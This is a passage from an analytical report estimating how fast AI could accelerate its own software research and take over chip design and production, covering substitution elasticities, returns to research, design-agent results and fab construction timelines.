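Forethought chose a median below most of the estimates because weaker AI will already have found the easiest improvements by the time full automation arrives. An eightfold speed-up in software progress would feel much less sudden if it were spread over several years than if it arrived with a single model. If computing power, which usually supplies half of AI progress, kept growing at its usual rate and contributing as much as before, AI progress as a whole would become 4.5 times as fast.

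### Would a shortage of compute cancel the gains?

All these estimates depend on how far extra thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. AI researchers might choose their experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. But they would still eventually have to test their ideas, which requires chips.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, which Tadepalli applies to research tasks, can also describe this trade-off between labour and compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and more labour can keep raising output even when compute is fixed. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute sets a ceiling. The table uses the standard formula with equal weights for labour and compute, and leaves out the losses from duplicated work:

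| σ | Research output with 900 times the labour | Research output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| 0.8 | 8× | 16× |
| 1 | 30× | no limit |
| 2.58 | about 300× | no limit |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and compute from 2014 to 2024. When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that can easily swap one for the other will buy much more compute per researcher, while one that needs both in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix.

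With 27 yearly observations, Whitfill and Wu got two opposite answers:

- **Counting raw compute**, they found that σ is 2.58. A 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute went with a 2.58% rise in compute per employee, so the two look like strong substitutes.
- **Counting near-frontier experiments**, they found that σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

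The second version measures a laboratory's research compute relative to the compute it uses to train its leading model. If leading models become ten times as large, a laboratory needs ten times the compute to run the same number of experiments at close to that size.

The same data gave opposite answers because the price of compute can be measured in two ways. Per unit, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if it could replace researchers. But models grew so quickly that a single near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to pay. Measured that way, laboratories spent a growing share on compute even as its price rose, which suggests that researchers could not replace it.

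Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went outside final training runs, which suggests that research used closer to nine times as much as training. Because the method relies on changes over time, σ would be affected if the ratio shifted, but not if it was wrong by a constant factor. The second estimate is especially sensitive to such a shift, since assuming a constant ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The staff numbers also include people who do no research, and much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and salary websites.

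Whitfill and Wu repeated both versions of their analysis with only DeepMind's data, without 2024, and with only the years since 2020. Labour and compute remained substitutes in the first version and complements in the second. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the first version gave a σ of 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They call this result qualitatively similar, although a σ below 1 indicates complements. The case for substitutes is therefore weaker than their main estimate suggests.

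The two versions differ on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues see evidence on both sides. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at frontier scale, but they can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. A laboratory could test this by ranking many new methods at several model sizes and checking whether the methods that work best in small models also work best in large ones. If the rankings held, AI researchers could make rapid progress with small experiments.

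More efficient software would not remove the bottleneck by itself. It reduces the compute a given experiment needs, but it also lets the laboratory train a more capable leading model, and experiments near that model's level then need as much compute as before. A laboratory could avoid the bottleneck for a while by holding its leading model at a fixed capability and using the compute it saves to run more experiments. It would give up some immediate progress in the hope of faster progress later.

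Whitfill has suggested that σ may fall over time. If so, software progress might speed up sharply and then stall once compute became scarce relative to AI labour.

### When progress keeps accelerating

An initial speed-up is a one-off gain. Progress keeps accelerating only if the supply of AI researchers grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding improvements.

Davidson and colleagues explain the condition with a simple system that turns inputs into outputs and reinvests a tenth of what it produces. Suppose 200 units of input produce 20 units of output. The system reinvests 2, so its inputs grow by 1%. Once inputs have doubled to 400, there are three possibilities:

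- If output has also doubled, to 40, the system reinvests 4 and inputs still grow by 1%.
- If output has quadrupled, to 80, it reinvests 8 and growth rises to 2%.
- If output has risen by only half, to 30, it reinvests 3 and growth falls to 0.75%.

The returns to software research, *r*, are the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1.

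The same condition follows from an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Substituting *A* for *E* and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

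growth rate of software ∝ *A*^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1.

Some improvements make AI more capable instead of cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues treat doubling training efficiency as equivalent to doubling the workforce, though they call this assumption questionable. The assumption could be too cautious, because many mediocre researchers may never match a brilliant one.

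### What the estimates of *r* show

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) provides the main estimates. According to Chan and colleagues, its central values for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these intervals extend below 1, so in those areas the data are compatible with progress that slows down after full automation.

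Results from other kinds of software vary even more. Davidson and colleagues list 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best solution under constraints), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for problem-solving programs. Forethought's own median for AI software is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which it reached by adjusting the image recognition figure five times:

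| Step | *r* after the step |
|---|---|
| Estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Add gains in capability from more efficient training | 2.8 |
| Add post-training enhancements | 4 |
| Allow for compute for experiments that no longer grows | 3 |
| Allow for the lack of larger hardware that would open up new methods | 1.7 |
| Allow for harder improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

The first two adjustments nearly triple the estimate, and the other three cut the result by 70%. Small changes to either group would reverse the conclusion. For example, Forethought multiplies *r* by about 1.45 to account for post-training enhancements. Multiplying by 1.2 instead would lower the final estimate to about 1, the boundary between acceleration and steady growth.

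The adjustment for experiments is the most disputable. Laboratories gained compute as well as researchers in the years behind these estimates, so some of the progress attributed to labour may have come from compute. Whitfill cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which makes labour's share about 41%. If research output depended on labour to that extent, and past growth in compute had only matched growth in staff, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates would fall to between 0.5 and 0.8 on a fixed stock of chips, so automated progress would slow down.

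Forethought makes a much smaller cut, from 4 to 3. It argues that laboratories used extra compute largely for bigger models, so they could not run more near-frontier experiments than before. If so, past progress happened without growth in the experiments that matter most. Whitfill and Wu's second version rests on the same view of experiments, but it also implies that a sudden large increase in AI labour would help little without more of these experiments.

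Counting researchers is another source of error. Ho and Whitfill count the people who have published papers in an area, which misses improvements that come from neighbouring fields. The equation is also based on economies in which research effort grew by a few per cent a year. Applying it to a workforce that grows a thousandfold within a few years means extrapolating far beyond anything economists have observed.

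### A tenfold acceleration in 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculate how software progress would speed up if Ho and Whitfill's estimates were right. Averaging the estimates for the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each time software doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, as recent doublings of training efficiency have.

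| Doubling | Time it takes | Total time so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 10.5 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 14.0 months |
| Seventh | 0.9 months | 16.0 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 17.2 months |

After nine doublings, software is 512 times as efficient as at the start and improving more than ten times as fast. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks.

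The calculation leaves out any initial speed-up, so the first doubling takes as long as it does today. If full automation immediately made software progress eight times as fast, each doubling would take an eighth as long, and all nine would take about two months in total.

Laboratories could not follow that curve by training a new model for each doubling. Even in the slower version, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, and the last four together take about as long as one of today's frontier training runs. To keep up, they would have to shorten their training runs drastically or rely on improvements that need no new base model. Ord's work on generation times implies that otherwise the doublings would stop getting shorter once the loop reached its minimum length.

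The value of λ is as questionable as that of *r*. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, so each extra researcher would add more than the last. Most models assume the opposite. Whitfill and Wu allow λ to be at most 1, and Forethought uses 0.6. With the same *r* but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold acceleration would take about three years instead of 17 months, and 20 doublings instead of nine. Forecasters who agree that progress will accelerate can therefore have very different views of how sudden the acceleration will be.

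### Putting the speed-up, the acceleration and the limits together

Acceleration also has to end eventually, because there is a limit to what software can do with a given amount of computing power. Forethought guesses that the first AI able to automate all AI research will take 10^28 operations to train, compared with about 10^24 for a human brain over a lifetime of learning. It then guesses how much more efficiently than humans AI could learn, for instance from better-organised material. Combining these guesses, it estimates that training could become between 10^6 and 10^16 times as efficient, an assumption it calls a massive uncertainty.

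It then ran a simulation many times with different values for the initial speed-up, *r*, the distance to the limits and the losses from parallel work. As software approaches the limits, *r* falls, so progress that begins by accelerating eventually slows. The results are:

| AI progress at recent rates | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
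| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These figures are for AI progress as a whole, but the simulation keeps the stock of chips fixed. Software alone must therefore produce the progress that software and chips used to produce together, so three years of AI progress requires six years of software progress. Forethought doubts that 30 years of progress could happen in one year without a major new approach to AI.

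Forethought also tried a version in which AI at first adds only 10% to the pace of software progress and builds up to its full effect over five years. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year hardly changed, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%. But Forethought also gave this version a higher *r* and more room for improvement, so the increase does not show that gradual automation leads to faster progress.

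The model assumes that σ equals 1, halfway between the two cases that Whitfill and Wu's results leave open. If labour and compute are strong complements, even the initial speed-ups of around 2× in the lower row could be too high.

### How close AI is to sustaining its own acceleration

AI can begin to sustain its own acceleration before it has automated all research. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 on Epoch AI's capability index, so Anthropic would reach the threshold Cunningham and colleagues estimate for this if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15%.

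The threshold comes from multiplying three quantities:

1. **The return to research effort** is about 1. Both algorithmic efficiency and the effort behind it have roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient.
2. **The effect of efficiency on capability** is about 6.5. A 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points, the same as 1% more training compute.
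3. **The effect of capability on research** is unknown. The product of all three exceeds 1 if this one exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

At the threshold, each gain leads to another of the same size. One point makes research 15% more productive, which eventually makes algorithms 15% more efficient, which adds another point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the recent effect of one point on research productivity was 9%. At that rate, one extra point leads to about 0.6 of a point, then 0.3, and the gains shrink toward zero.

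The 9% figure comes from comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. The newer model scores 16 points higher. The calculation assumes that AI brought no clear productivity gain with the older model and a fourfold gain with the newer one, as Anthropic's staff reported. A gain of 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, is about fourfold.

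The fourfold figure is probably too high. If the true gain were twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, each point would have added only about 4%. The staff were also describing Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8. And labour is only one input to research, so output rises by less than researchers' productivity.

However, an average over 15 months can hide a recent rise. Suppose the first eight points raised productivity to 1.4 times its original level and the next eight raised it to four times the original level. Each of the later points would have added about 14%, almost enough to reach the threshold.

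The threshold is just as uncertain, because nobody outside the laboratories knows how fast algorithms or research effort have grown since 2024. Changing one growth rate at a time gives these results:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 15% |
| 3.5× | 3× | 13% |
| 10× | 3× | 7% |
| 3× | 5× | 23% |

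If efficiency is growing tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the 9% estimate would already be above the loop's threshold. If research effort has grown fivefold a year, perhaps because laboratories now run so many coding agents, 9% is less than half the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the effect of capability without a staff survey. They multiply AI labour's share of all research spending by the increase in the number of copies that would match a one-point gain in capability. Studies suggest that this increase is 15% to 30%. Even at 30%, AI labour would have to make up about half of all research spending, including experiments, to reach the threshold. At a share of 19%, roughly the minimum for OpenAI when experiments are excluded, a one-point gain would raise research output by 3% to 6%. This supports the view that the loop is still too weak, though the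 studies date from 2023 and cover older models.

Crossing the threshold might speed up progress only briefly. Suppose a training process has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI learns to improve just one of them. Even if AI cut that part's compute use to almost nothing, the whole process would become only about twice as efficient, and further progress would depend on the other part. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

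A spurt could be narrow as well as short. AI might become extremely good at the computer-checkable optimisation problems that help train its successor, but improve slowly at work that depends on judgement or scarce data. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Software research could then move very fast while AI's ability to design a new manufacturing process or run a factory improved much more slowly.

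## How AI could take over chip research and design

Developing a leading-edge chip takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). Krishna, Krishna and Chin work for Verkor, which builds an AI chip designer, so they have an interest in making conventional chip design look slow. But *RSI 的新闭环* (Huxiu, 2026), an article for investors, gives a similar figure of 18 to 24 months and claims that AI is cutting this to less than a year.

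A chip goes through eight main steps between the first idea and the data centre:

| Step | What happens | Desk work? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers decide what the chip will compute and how data will move through it | Yes |
| Circuit description | They write the design in a hardware language, in a form called RTL | Yes |
| Verification | They simulate the circuit and use mathematical checks to find bugs | Yes |
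| Layout | Software turns the description into logic gates, then places and wires them | Yes, with long computer runs |
| Release to the fab, or tape-out | The company sends off the final layout, from which a supplier makes the masks that carry the circuit pattern | Mostly |
| Wafer processing | The fab builds the circuits on silicon, layer by layer | No |
| Packaging | A plant cuts up the wafer and connects the chips to memory and power | No |
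| Installation | Technicians put the chips into servers and the servers into a data centre | No |

The 18 to 36 months cover the steps up to tape-out. Verification alone takes an estimated 60–70% of the design effort, according to *Understanding Inference-Time Token Allocation and Coverage Limits in Agentic Hardware Verification* (2026). Forethought allows "many months" after tape-out for printing a stock of chips.

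AI can shorten chip design without shortening manufacturing and installation. Krishna and colleagues predict that small expert teams with AI will tape out the most complex designs in three to six months. If AI cuts the design time from 24 months to three, while manufacturing and installation still take nine, the project takes 12 months instead of 33. An eightfold speedup in design would therefore make the whole project less than three times as fast.

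### New designs and new manufacturing processes

This timetable assumes the fab already has a process for making the chip. When NVIDIA designs for an existing TSMC process, it gets layout rules and a library of standard parts, and software can check the design against both.

Developing a new chip manufacturing process takes years. TSMC's engineers have to find materials, chemical recipes and machine settings that produce billions of working transistors, and they test changes by running real wafers through the fab. A new lithography machine from ASML takes even longer to improve chips, because ASML must invent and build it before a chipmaker can install it and develop a process around it.

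Forethought puts all of this in the chip technology loop, whose work it defines as entirely virtual. But it also says that hardware experiments must happen in the physical world, which makes it harder to give AI automatic feedback. The two statements can be consistent if the loop includes the thinking but not the handling of wafers. An AI process engineer would still have to wait for the wafers, though, so AI could take over design much faster than it takes over process research.

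### What AI already contributes to working chips

Google's AlphaChip learns by trial and reward to arrange a circuit's large blocks, called macros, on the surface of a chip. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) claimed that the method gets faster and better as it works on more chips, and that its layouts match or beat those of human experts. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it had used AlphaChip in three generations of TPUs, Google's own AI processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*.

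Other researchers dispute that AlphaChip is better than older software. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) compared it with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and mostly keeps those that help. Annealing produced better layouts with far less computing power.

*That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), a reply by AlphaChip's creators, objects that an earlier test by the critics used too little computing power and skipped pre-training, the practice on previous chips that is meant to make the method good. The updated assessment, since revised, therefore also starts from the pre-trained version that Google released in August 2024, and annealing still does better. AlphaChip's defenders also point out that Google has used it in production on blocks with more than 500 macros, but annealing also did better on a test case with 532 macros.

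Google's use of AlphaChip in production shows that it works well enough to rely on, but not that it beats a cheaper method. The dispute also affects how much evidence AlphaChip provides of a handover from people to AI, because if ordinary software could have placed the blocks equally well, Google mainly replaced one program with another.

AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, changes the circuit itself. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, starting code and a program that scores results. Language models propose changes to the code, the scoring program tests them, and the best correct versions become the starting points for further changes.

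Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI, and that Google was building the change into an upcoming chip. It also reported that a separate software change had made one important routine 23% faster on existing chips, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. The software change could help the next training run without waiting for a new TPU, as the circuit change had to.

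NVIDIA reports larger savings on particular tasks. Adapting a library of standard circuit parts to a new manufacturing process used to take eight engineers ten months, and AI now does it overnight, according to Tom's Hardware. That saves about 80 engineer-months, or roughly 1% of the 7,200 in a two-year project with 300 engineers. NVIDIA's Bill Dally also says some AI-made circuits are 20 or 30% better than human designs (PC Gamer).

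Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom to run AI models, is the best example so far of AI helping throughout a real project. OpenAI says AI worked on implementation, verification and arithmetic circuits, and that the project went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Compared with human baselines, AI-assisted designs improved one type of multiplier by 56% and an accumulator, which adds up results, by 10%. They also cut the area of the chip's matrix units by 10%.

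Nine months is a quarter to half of the usual time. It is unclear how much of the speedup came from AI, since Broadcom is an experienced chip company and nobody built the same chip without AI for comparison. People also chose the chip's architecture.

### Agents that design a chip from start to finish

The newest systems attempt the whole chip design process. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna and colleagues gave an agent a 219-word list of requirements for a simple processor, and it produced a complete layout in twelve hours.

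The agent first wrote and reviewed a design proposal, then coded each part and wrote tests for it. Next it ran test programs on the whole processor and compared every result with that of Spike, a trusted simulator. It traced one mismatch to instructions that the processor should have discarded after a jump but had carried out. Finally it read reports on signal delays and redesigned the slow parts of the circuit.

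The layout reached an estimated 1.48 GHz, short of the required 1.6 GHz, with performance similar to that of a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011. The agent sometimes treated a hardware description, in which everything happens in parallel, as if it were a program that runs line by line, and it once wrongly reasoned that fewer lines of code would mean a faster circuit. Krishna and colleagues blame these mistakes on the large amount of ordinary software in the models' training data.

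Those results date from about December 2025. By May 2026, a new version of the agent, running on models released in April, had spent 80 hours designing an accelerator that compresses an AI model's working memory (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, *Design Conductor 2.0*, 2026). It started from a research paper and a short brief instead of a tight specification, and worked out the architecture itself. The company says the new version can handle tasks 80 times as large. These are the company's claims about its own product, but an improvement anywhere near that large in five months would be as fast as the changes in software research.

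An academic system goes further towards a layout that a fab could make. *ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that turned a written specification into a layout for a small processor with memory and input-output circuits, without human help after the start. The agents fixed 12 recorded problems over 16 sessions and reduced the wiring errors from 82,385 to zero. The finished layout has about 224,000 logic cells and passed the standard pre-manufacturing checks.

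No one has manufactured that chip. The start-up Architect Labs also says its AI designed an accelerator, Redwood, in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects, but so far the design runs only on an FPGA, a general-purpose chip that engineers can rewire. All of these designs are far smaller or simpler than a leading AI processor such as NVIDIA's Blackwell B200, announced in 2024, which has 208 billion transistors.

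The companies that sell chip design software report large gains on commercial projects. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* collects their claims and notes that every speed-up comes from a vendor or a customer. They include:

| Company | Work | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence | One loop of checking a circuit description | More than 40×, from five weeks to under a day |
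| Synopsys | Time to a validated circuit description | Up to 50× |
| Synopsys | Specification to verified circuit description | 2×, up to 5× in some cases |
| Synopsys | Time spent debugging | 25–40% |
| Fujitsu, using Synopsys tools | Productivity in writing circuit descriptions | 10–30% |

The largest reported speedups are for the narrowest tasks, so they speed up a whole project much less. For example, if verification takes 60% of a design project and AI makes it 40 times as fast, the whole project becomes only about 2.4 times as fast. Layout is harder to speed up because a single run of the software can take days or weeks, and the result has to be judged on trade-offs between speed, power and area rather than as a pass or fail.

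### What earlier design software did to engineers' work

Chip designers have handed large parts of their job to software before. Programs that turn a written description of a circuit into logic gates reached the market in the late 1980s, and over roughly the next decade they replaced drawing the gates by hand for most digital designs. Engineers wrote the descriptions instead. Chips grew much larger, and checking them became a bigger part of the job.

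Machine learning tools spread faster. Synopsys introduced its first, DSO.ai, in 2020, and by 2023–2024 both Synopsys and Cadence reported that customers had used such tools on hundreds of chip designs. The tools tried thousands of layout options and learned from earlier attempts. Engineers still set the goals, ran the individual programs, studied the results and decided what to try next.

The precedent suggests that chip companies adopt a useful tool within a few years, but that people then find other work. People may not find other work once companies adopt agents, because agents take over the work that earlier tools left to engineers. An agent can set up a layout run, read the report, change the circuit and start again.

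It also helps that the industry already has the programs an agent needs. Synopsys plans to release Autopilot, a set of seven specialised agents, for general use by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Existing Synopsys customers could try it without rebuilding their whole design process.

### Why the handover could be slower than in software

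Forethought's main reason is that chip researchers don't work at AI laboratories and often pass their knowledge from master to apprentice. Engineers may never have written down their sense of which circuits will be too slow or which furnace settings will ruin a wafer.

The two Design Conductor reports suggest that this obstacle is weaker in circuit design than Forethought assumed. The first agent often chose poor architectures, but it corrected them when the timing software showed what was wrong. Its successor made better choices from the start. An agent can make up for some missing experience by running thousands of quick trials, but not in process research if each trial takes weeks in a fab.

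Even the knowledge that companies have recorded is mostly secret. NVIDIA trained its internal models on the circuit descriptions and design documents for every GPU it has designed, and outsiders cannot get those documents or descriptions. TSMC also keeps its manufacturing data secret, and ASML does the same with the details of its machines. To train on all of this, an AI laboratory would need agreements with many firms, some of which compete with one another.

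A general agent can still use secret data if it works inside the company that owns the data, as Autopilot does alongside customers' own models and data. Secrecy would then slow the handover to AI at some companies more than others. NVIDIA could automate most of its design within a year, while a smaller company with few past designs lagged behind. Because a handful of firms design most AI chips, even an uneven handover could change the pace of the whole field.

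Chip projects also require much coordination between firms. If a supplier delivers a circuit block four weeks late, for example, several teams may have to change their plans. WFTV's *AI agents take on coordination work in chip development* describes a start-up, Tymeline, that is building agents to manage such delays. Its founder says managers often rely on information one or two weeks old. AI may therefore save time between tasks as well as within them, though Tymeline has published no measured results from real projects.

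Design errors are expensive because a company can't patch a faulty circuit. The masks for a chip made with TSMC's newest process cost more than $30 million, and a serious bug can mean buying a new set and waiting for the fab to make the chip again. Only 5% of companies in a 2026 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group said their chip had worked the first time, down from 14.4% in 2024. The scientist who leads the survey warns against attributing the fall to a single cause.

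These figures are a reason for caution, but they also show how often human teams fail. A new set of masks, at $30 million, costs less than a tenth of the $400 million needed to develop a leading chip. If AI saved a quarter of that budget, a company could buy three extra sets and still save money. The months lost to a second attempt matter more than the money, especially for an AI chip that a rival could overtake.

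### How much a simulation can check

The usual reply to all these concerns is that chip design is digital, so an agent can simulate a circuit as often as needed and learn from the results without a person judging them. This argument is strong for the parts of design that have a clear right answer. The Design Conductor agent, for example, could use Spike to find out exactly what a correct processor would do, and it kept working until its own processor did the same.

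A new kind of chip may have no such reference, so someone has to decide what the tests should check. An AI system can write tests that its own faulty design passes. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) warns that a design can pass every available check by the software tools without doing what its designers intended.

Results on verification are mixed. *Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design* (Vedantam, 2026) describes an agent that raised test coverage to 100% on three small circuits. But coverage measures which situations the tests have reached, not whether the data were correct in those situations. A separate monitor found a bug in Vedantam's test code.

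*Agentic AI-based Coverage Closure for Formal Verification* (Pothireddypalli, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also reports better coverage on a set of designs that includes some internal ones. Three of the four researchers work for the chipmaker Infineon. ChipOmni did less well on a harder test. It wrote formal rules that 83 real designs should always obey, but these rules caught only 18.3% of the faults that researchers had planted, compared with 10.2% for the baseline.

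Simulation is also slow. Design Conductor 2.0 could test its accelerator on a full AI model only with a context of 64 tokens, because the company had too few simulation servers. A real user might need thousands of tokens. This limit should ease as computing power grows, but that power could also go to training AI.

People are therefore likely to keep approving designs before tape-out, and Synopsys says they will. The transition could still finish, because a committee that spends a week reviewing a finished design contributes little to progress if it nearly always approves. However, Krishna and colleagues find that human review is already the main bottleneck for their agent. If people have to understand every important choice before they sign off, they will still limit the pace of design even when AI does nearly all the work.

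The handover to AI in circuit design could be almost as sudden as in software, since much of circuit design is also coding with automatic tests. Process research and lithography should follow more slowly. Forethought's ranking of chip technology between software and chip production is reasonable as an average, but it doesn't show the large difference between circuit design and these other two fields.

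### How much faster chips could improve

Forethought cites interviews in which chip specialists thought that an AI designing chips 100 times as fast as people might multiply the computing power a dollar buys by 1.5 to 4 within a year. A perfect GPU design might multiply it by 10 to 100 or more. Forethought assumes that this would take two years.

Turning these gains into speed-ups requires an estimate of ordinary progress. Forethought doesn't state one, and its four results imply growth of anywhere from 18% to 41% a year, so they can't all come from the same baseline. Epoch AI's figure for computing power per dollar, 1.35× a year, gives a consistent comparison:

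speed-up = ln(gain) ÷ (years × ln 1.35)

| Gain in computing power per dollar | Forethought's speed-up | Speed-up from a baseline of 1.35× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× in one year | 2× | 1.4× |
| 4× in one year | 4× | 4.6× |
| 10× in two years | 4× | 3.8× |
| 100× in two years | 14× | 7.7× |

The largest change is at the top, where Forethought's 14× falls to 7.7×. If the specialists meant gains on top of ordinary progress, every figure in the last column would rise by 1. But if ordinary progress is now 49% a year, as Epoch AI finds for AI chips since 2023, a gain of 1.5× in one year would be no speed-up, and the range for the fast designer would be 1.0× to 3.5×.

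Even the higher figures are modest for a designer who works 100 times as fast. Under Forethought's formula for software research, the same thinking speed would produce a tenfold speed-up. The specialists may expect tighter bottlenecks in chip design, or they may have been more cautious. The estimate for a perfect GPU is also closer to a limit than a forecast, because a company can make the jump to a perfect design only once. Better manufacturing would add further gains, and Davidson and colleagues think returns to hardware research are high enough for progress to keep accelerating.

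Better chips also take time to raise the world's total computing power, because the old ones keep running. Suppose the total grows 2.5-fold a year, and new chips suddenly become twice as powerful for the same money. A year after the first of these chips left the packaging plant, the world would have four times as much computing power as at the start instead of 2.5 times as much, a gain of only 60% from the better chips.

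## How AI and robots could take over chip production

Better designs don't increase the number of chips that fabs can make. Once the existing fabs are full, more chips require another fab.

Construction crews first put up the building and its clean room, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers. Technicians then install lithography machines and the tools that deposit, etch and measure thin layers of material. A large fab can have 2,000 tools, with an average of 50 connections each for power, gases, chemicals and other supplies, according to Semiconductor Digest. That makes about 100,000 connections in one plant.

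A fab's building costs less than its equipment, which makes up more than 80% of the capital cost, according to *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* by Exyte, a company that builds fabs. The equipment comes from companies with their own factories and suppliers. A fab also needs a steady supply of blank wafers, specialty gases and light-sensitive chemicals. An AI processor needs packaging and memory chips too, and the memory usually comes from other companies' fabs.

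### How long a new fab takes

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says it takes two to three years to build a fab and another one to two years to ramp up its output, with "no shortcuts" (SemiWiki). By his figures, a new fab takes three to five years to become fully productive.

Past averages are a little shorter, partly because they only count the time until production begins. *No Permits No Fabs*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers about 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. TrendForce gives the averages in the middle column below. The last column has Exyte's more recent figures, which also include the time for permits and design.

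| Place | Start of construction to production, 1990–2020 | Exyte's figure, including permits and design |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days | |
| South Korea | 620 days | |
| Taiwan | 654 days | 19 months, to handover of the building |
| Europe | 690 days, including the Middle East | 34 months |
| China | 701 days | |
| United States | 736 days | 38 months, to the first wafers |

American fabs use much the same equipment as Taiwanese ones, so a large part of the gap in construction time must come from permits, labour and organisation. AI might help American builders catch up, but faster permits could do the same without AI. CSET wants federal, state and local governments to speed up fab construction. Catching up would be a one-off gain, however, and Taiwan's own fabs still take more than a year and a half to build.

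Announcements can make fabs look quicker to build than they are. In April 2026 Wei said TSMC was adding a fab in Tainan, Taiwan, that would begin volume production in the first half of 2027 (TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026)). That is 9 to 14 months later, so unless Wei's figure of two to three years is wrong, work must have begun well before the announcement. In October TSMC said it would build another fab in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, and that its second fab in Japan would follow in 2028 (NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看* (2026)).

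Much of the wait for a new chip factory's output comes after the building is finished. TSMC has completed its second Arizona fab and is installing the tools, but volume production will not start until the third quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Elon Musk aims for Terafab, a planned chip project of Tesla and SpaceX, to produce a test chip in May or June 2027 and reach volume production more than a year later, in the second half of 2028. He calls this schedule very uncertain.

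Companies can still increase output quickly by building many fabs at once. TSMC is building and equipping about 20, compared with the usual four or five (Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*). If each takes three years, the company would go from finishing about one and a half fabs a year to almost seven, although no single fab would be ready sooner. People are managing this expansion, so AI would later have to beat a pace much faster than the historical one.

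### What held back supply in 2026

Wei said in October that TSMC could not fully meet demand for CoWoS, the packaging that joins AI processors to their memory, even though it expands capacity greatly every year. Advanced wafers are also scarce, and TechSoda expects supply to stay tight for the next three years. These shortages make it harder to fix the problem by adding one more fab, because extra processors are useless without packaging and memory. Memory prices are also a concern, and a reader of an analysis by the researcher Damon Binder, discussed below, called RAM a good indicator of what happens when a supply chain has to speed up suddenly.

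Electricity could become the next limit. TSMC sent teams to the United States to check whether the cloud companies its customers supply were building their data centres on time and had enough power. Wei said the findings were encouraging (NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026)). This suggests there will be enough power for the chips TSMC already plans to make, but it is little evidence that there would be enough if robots multiplied the number of fabs.

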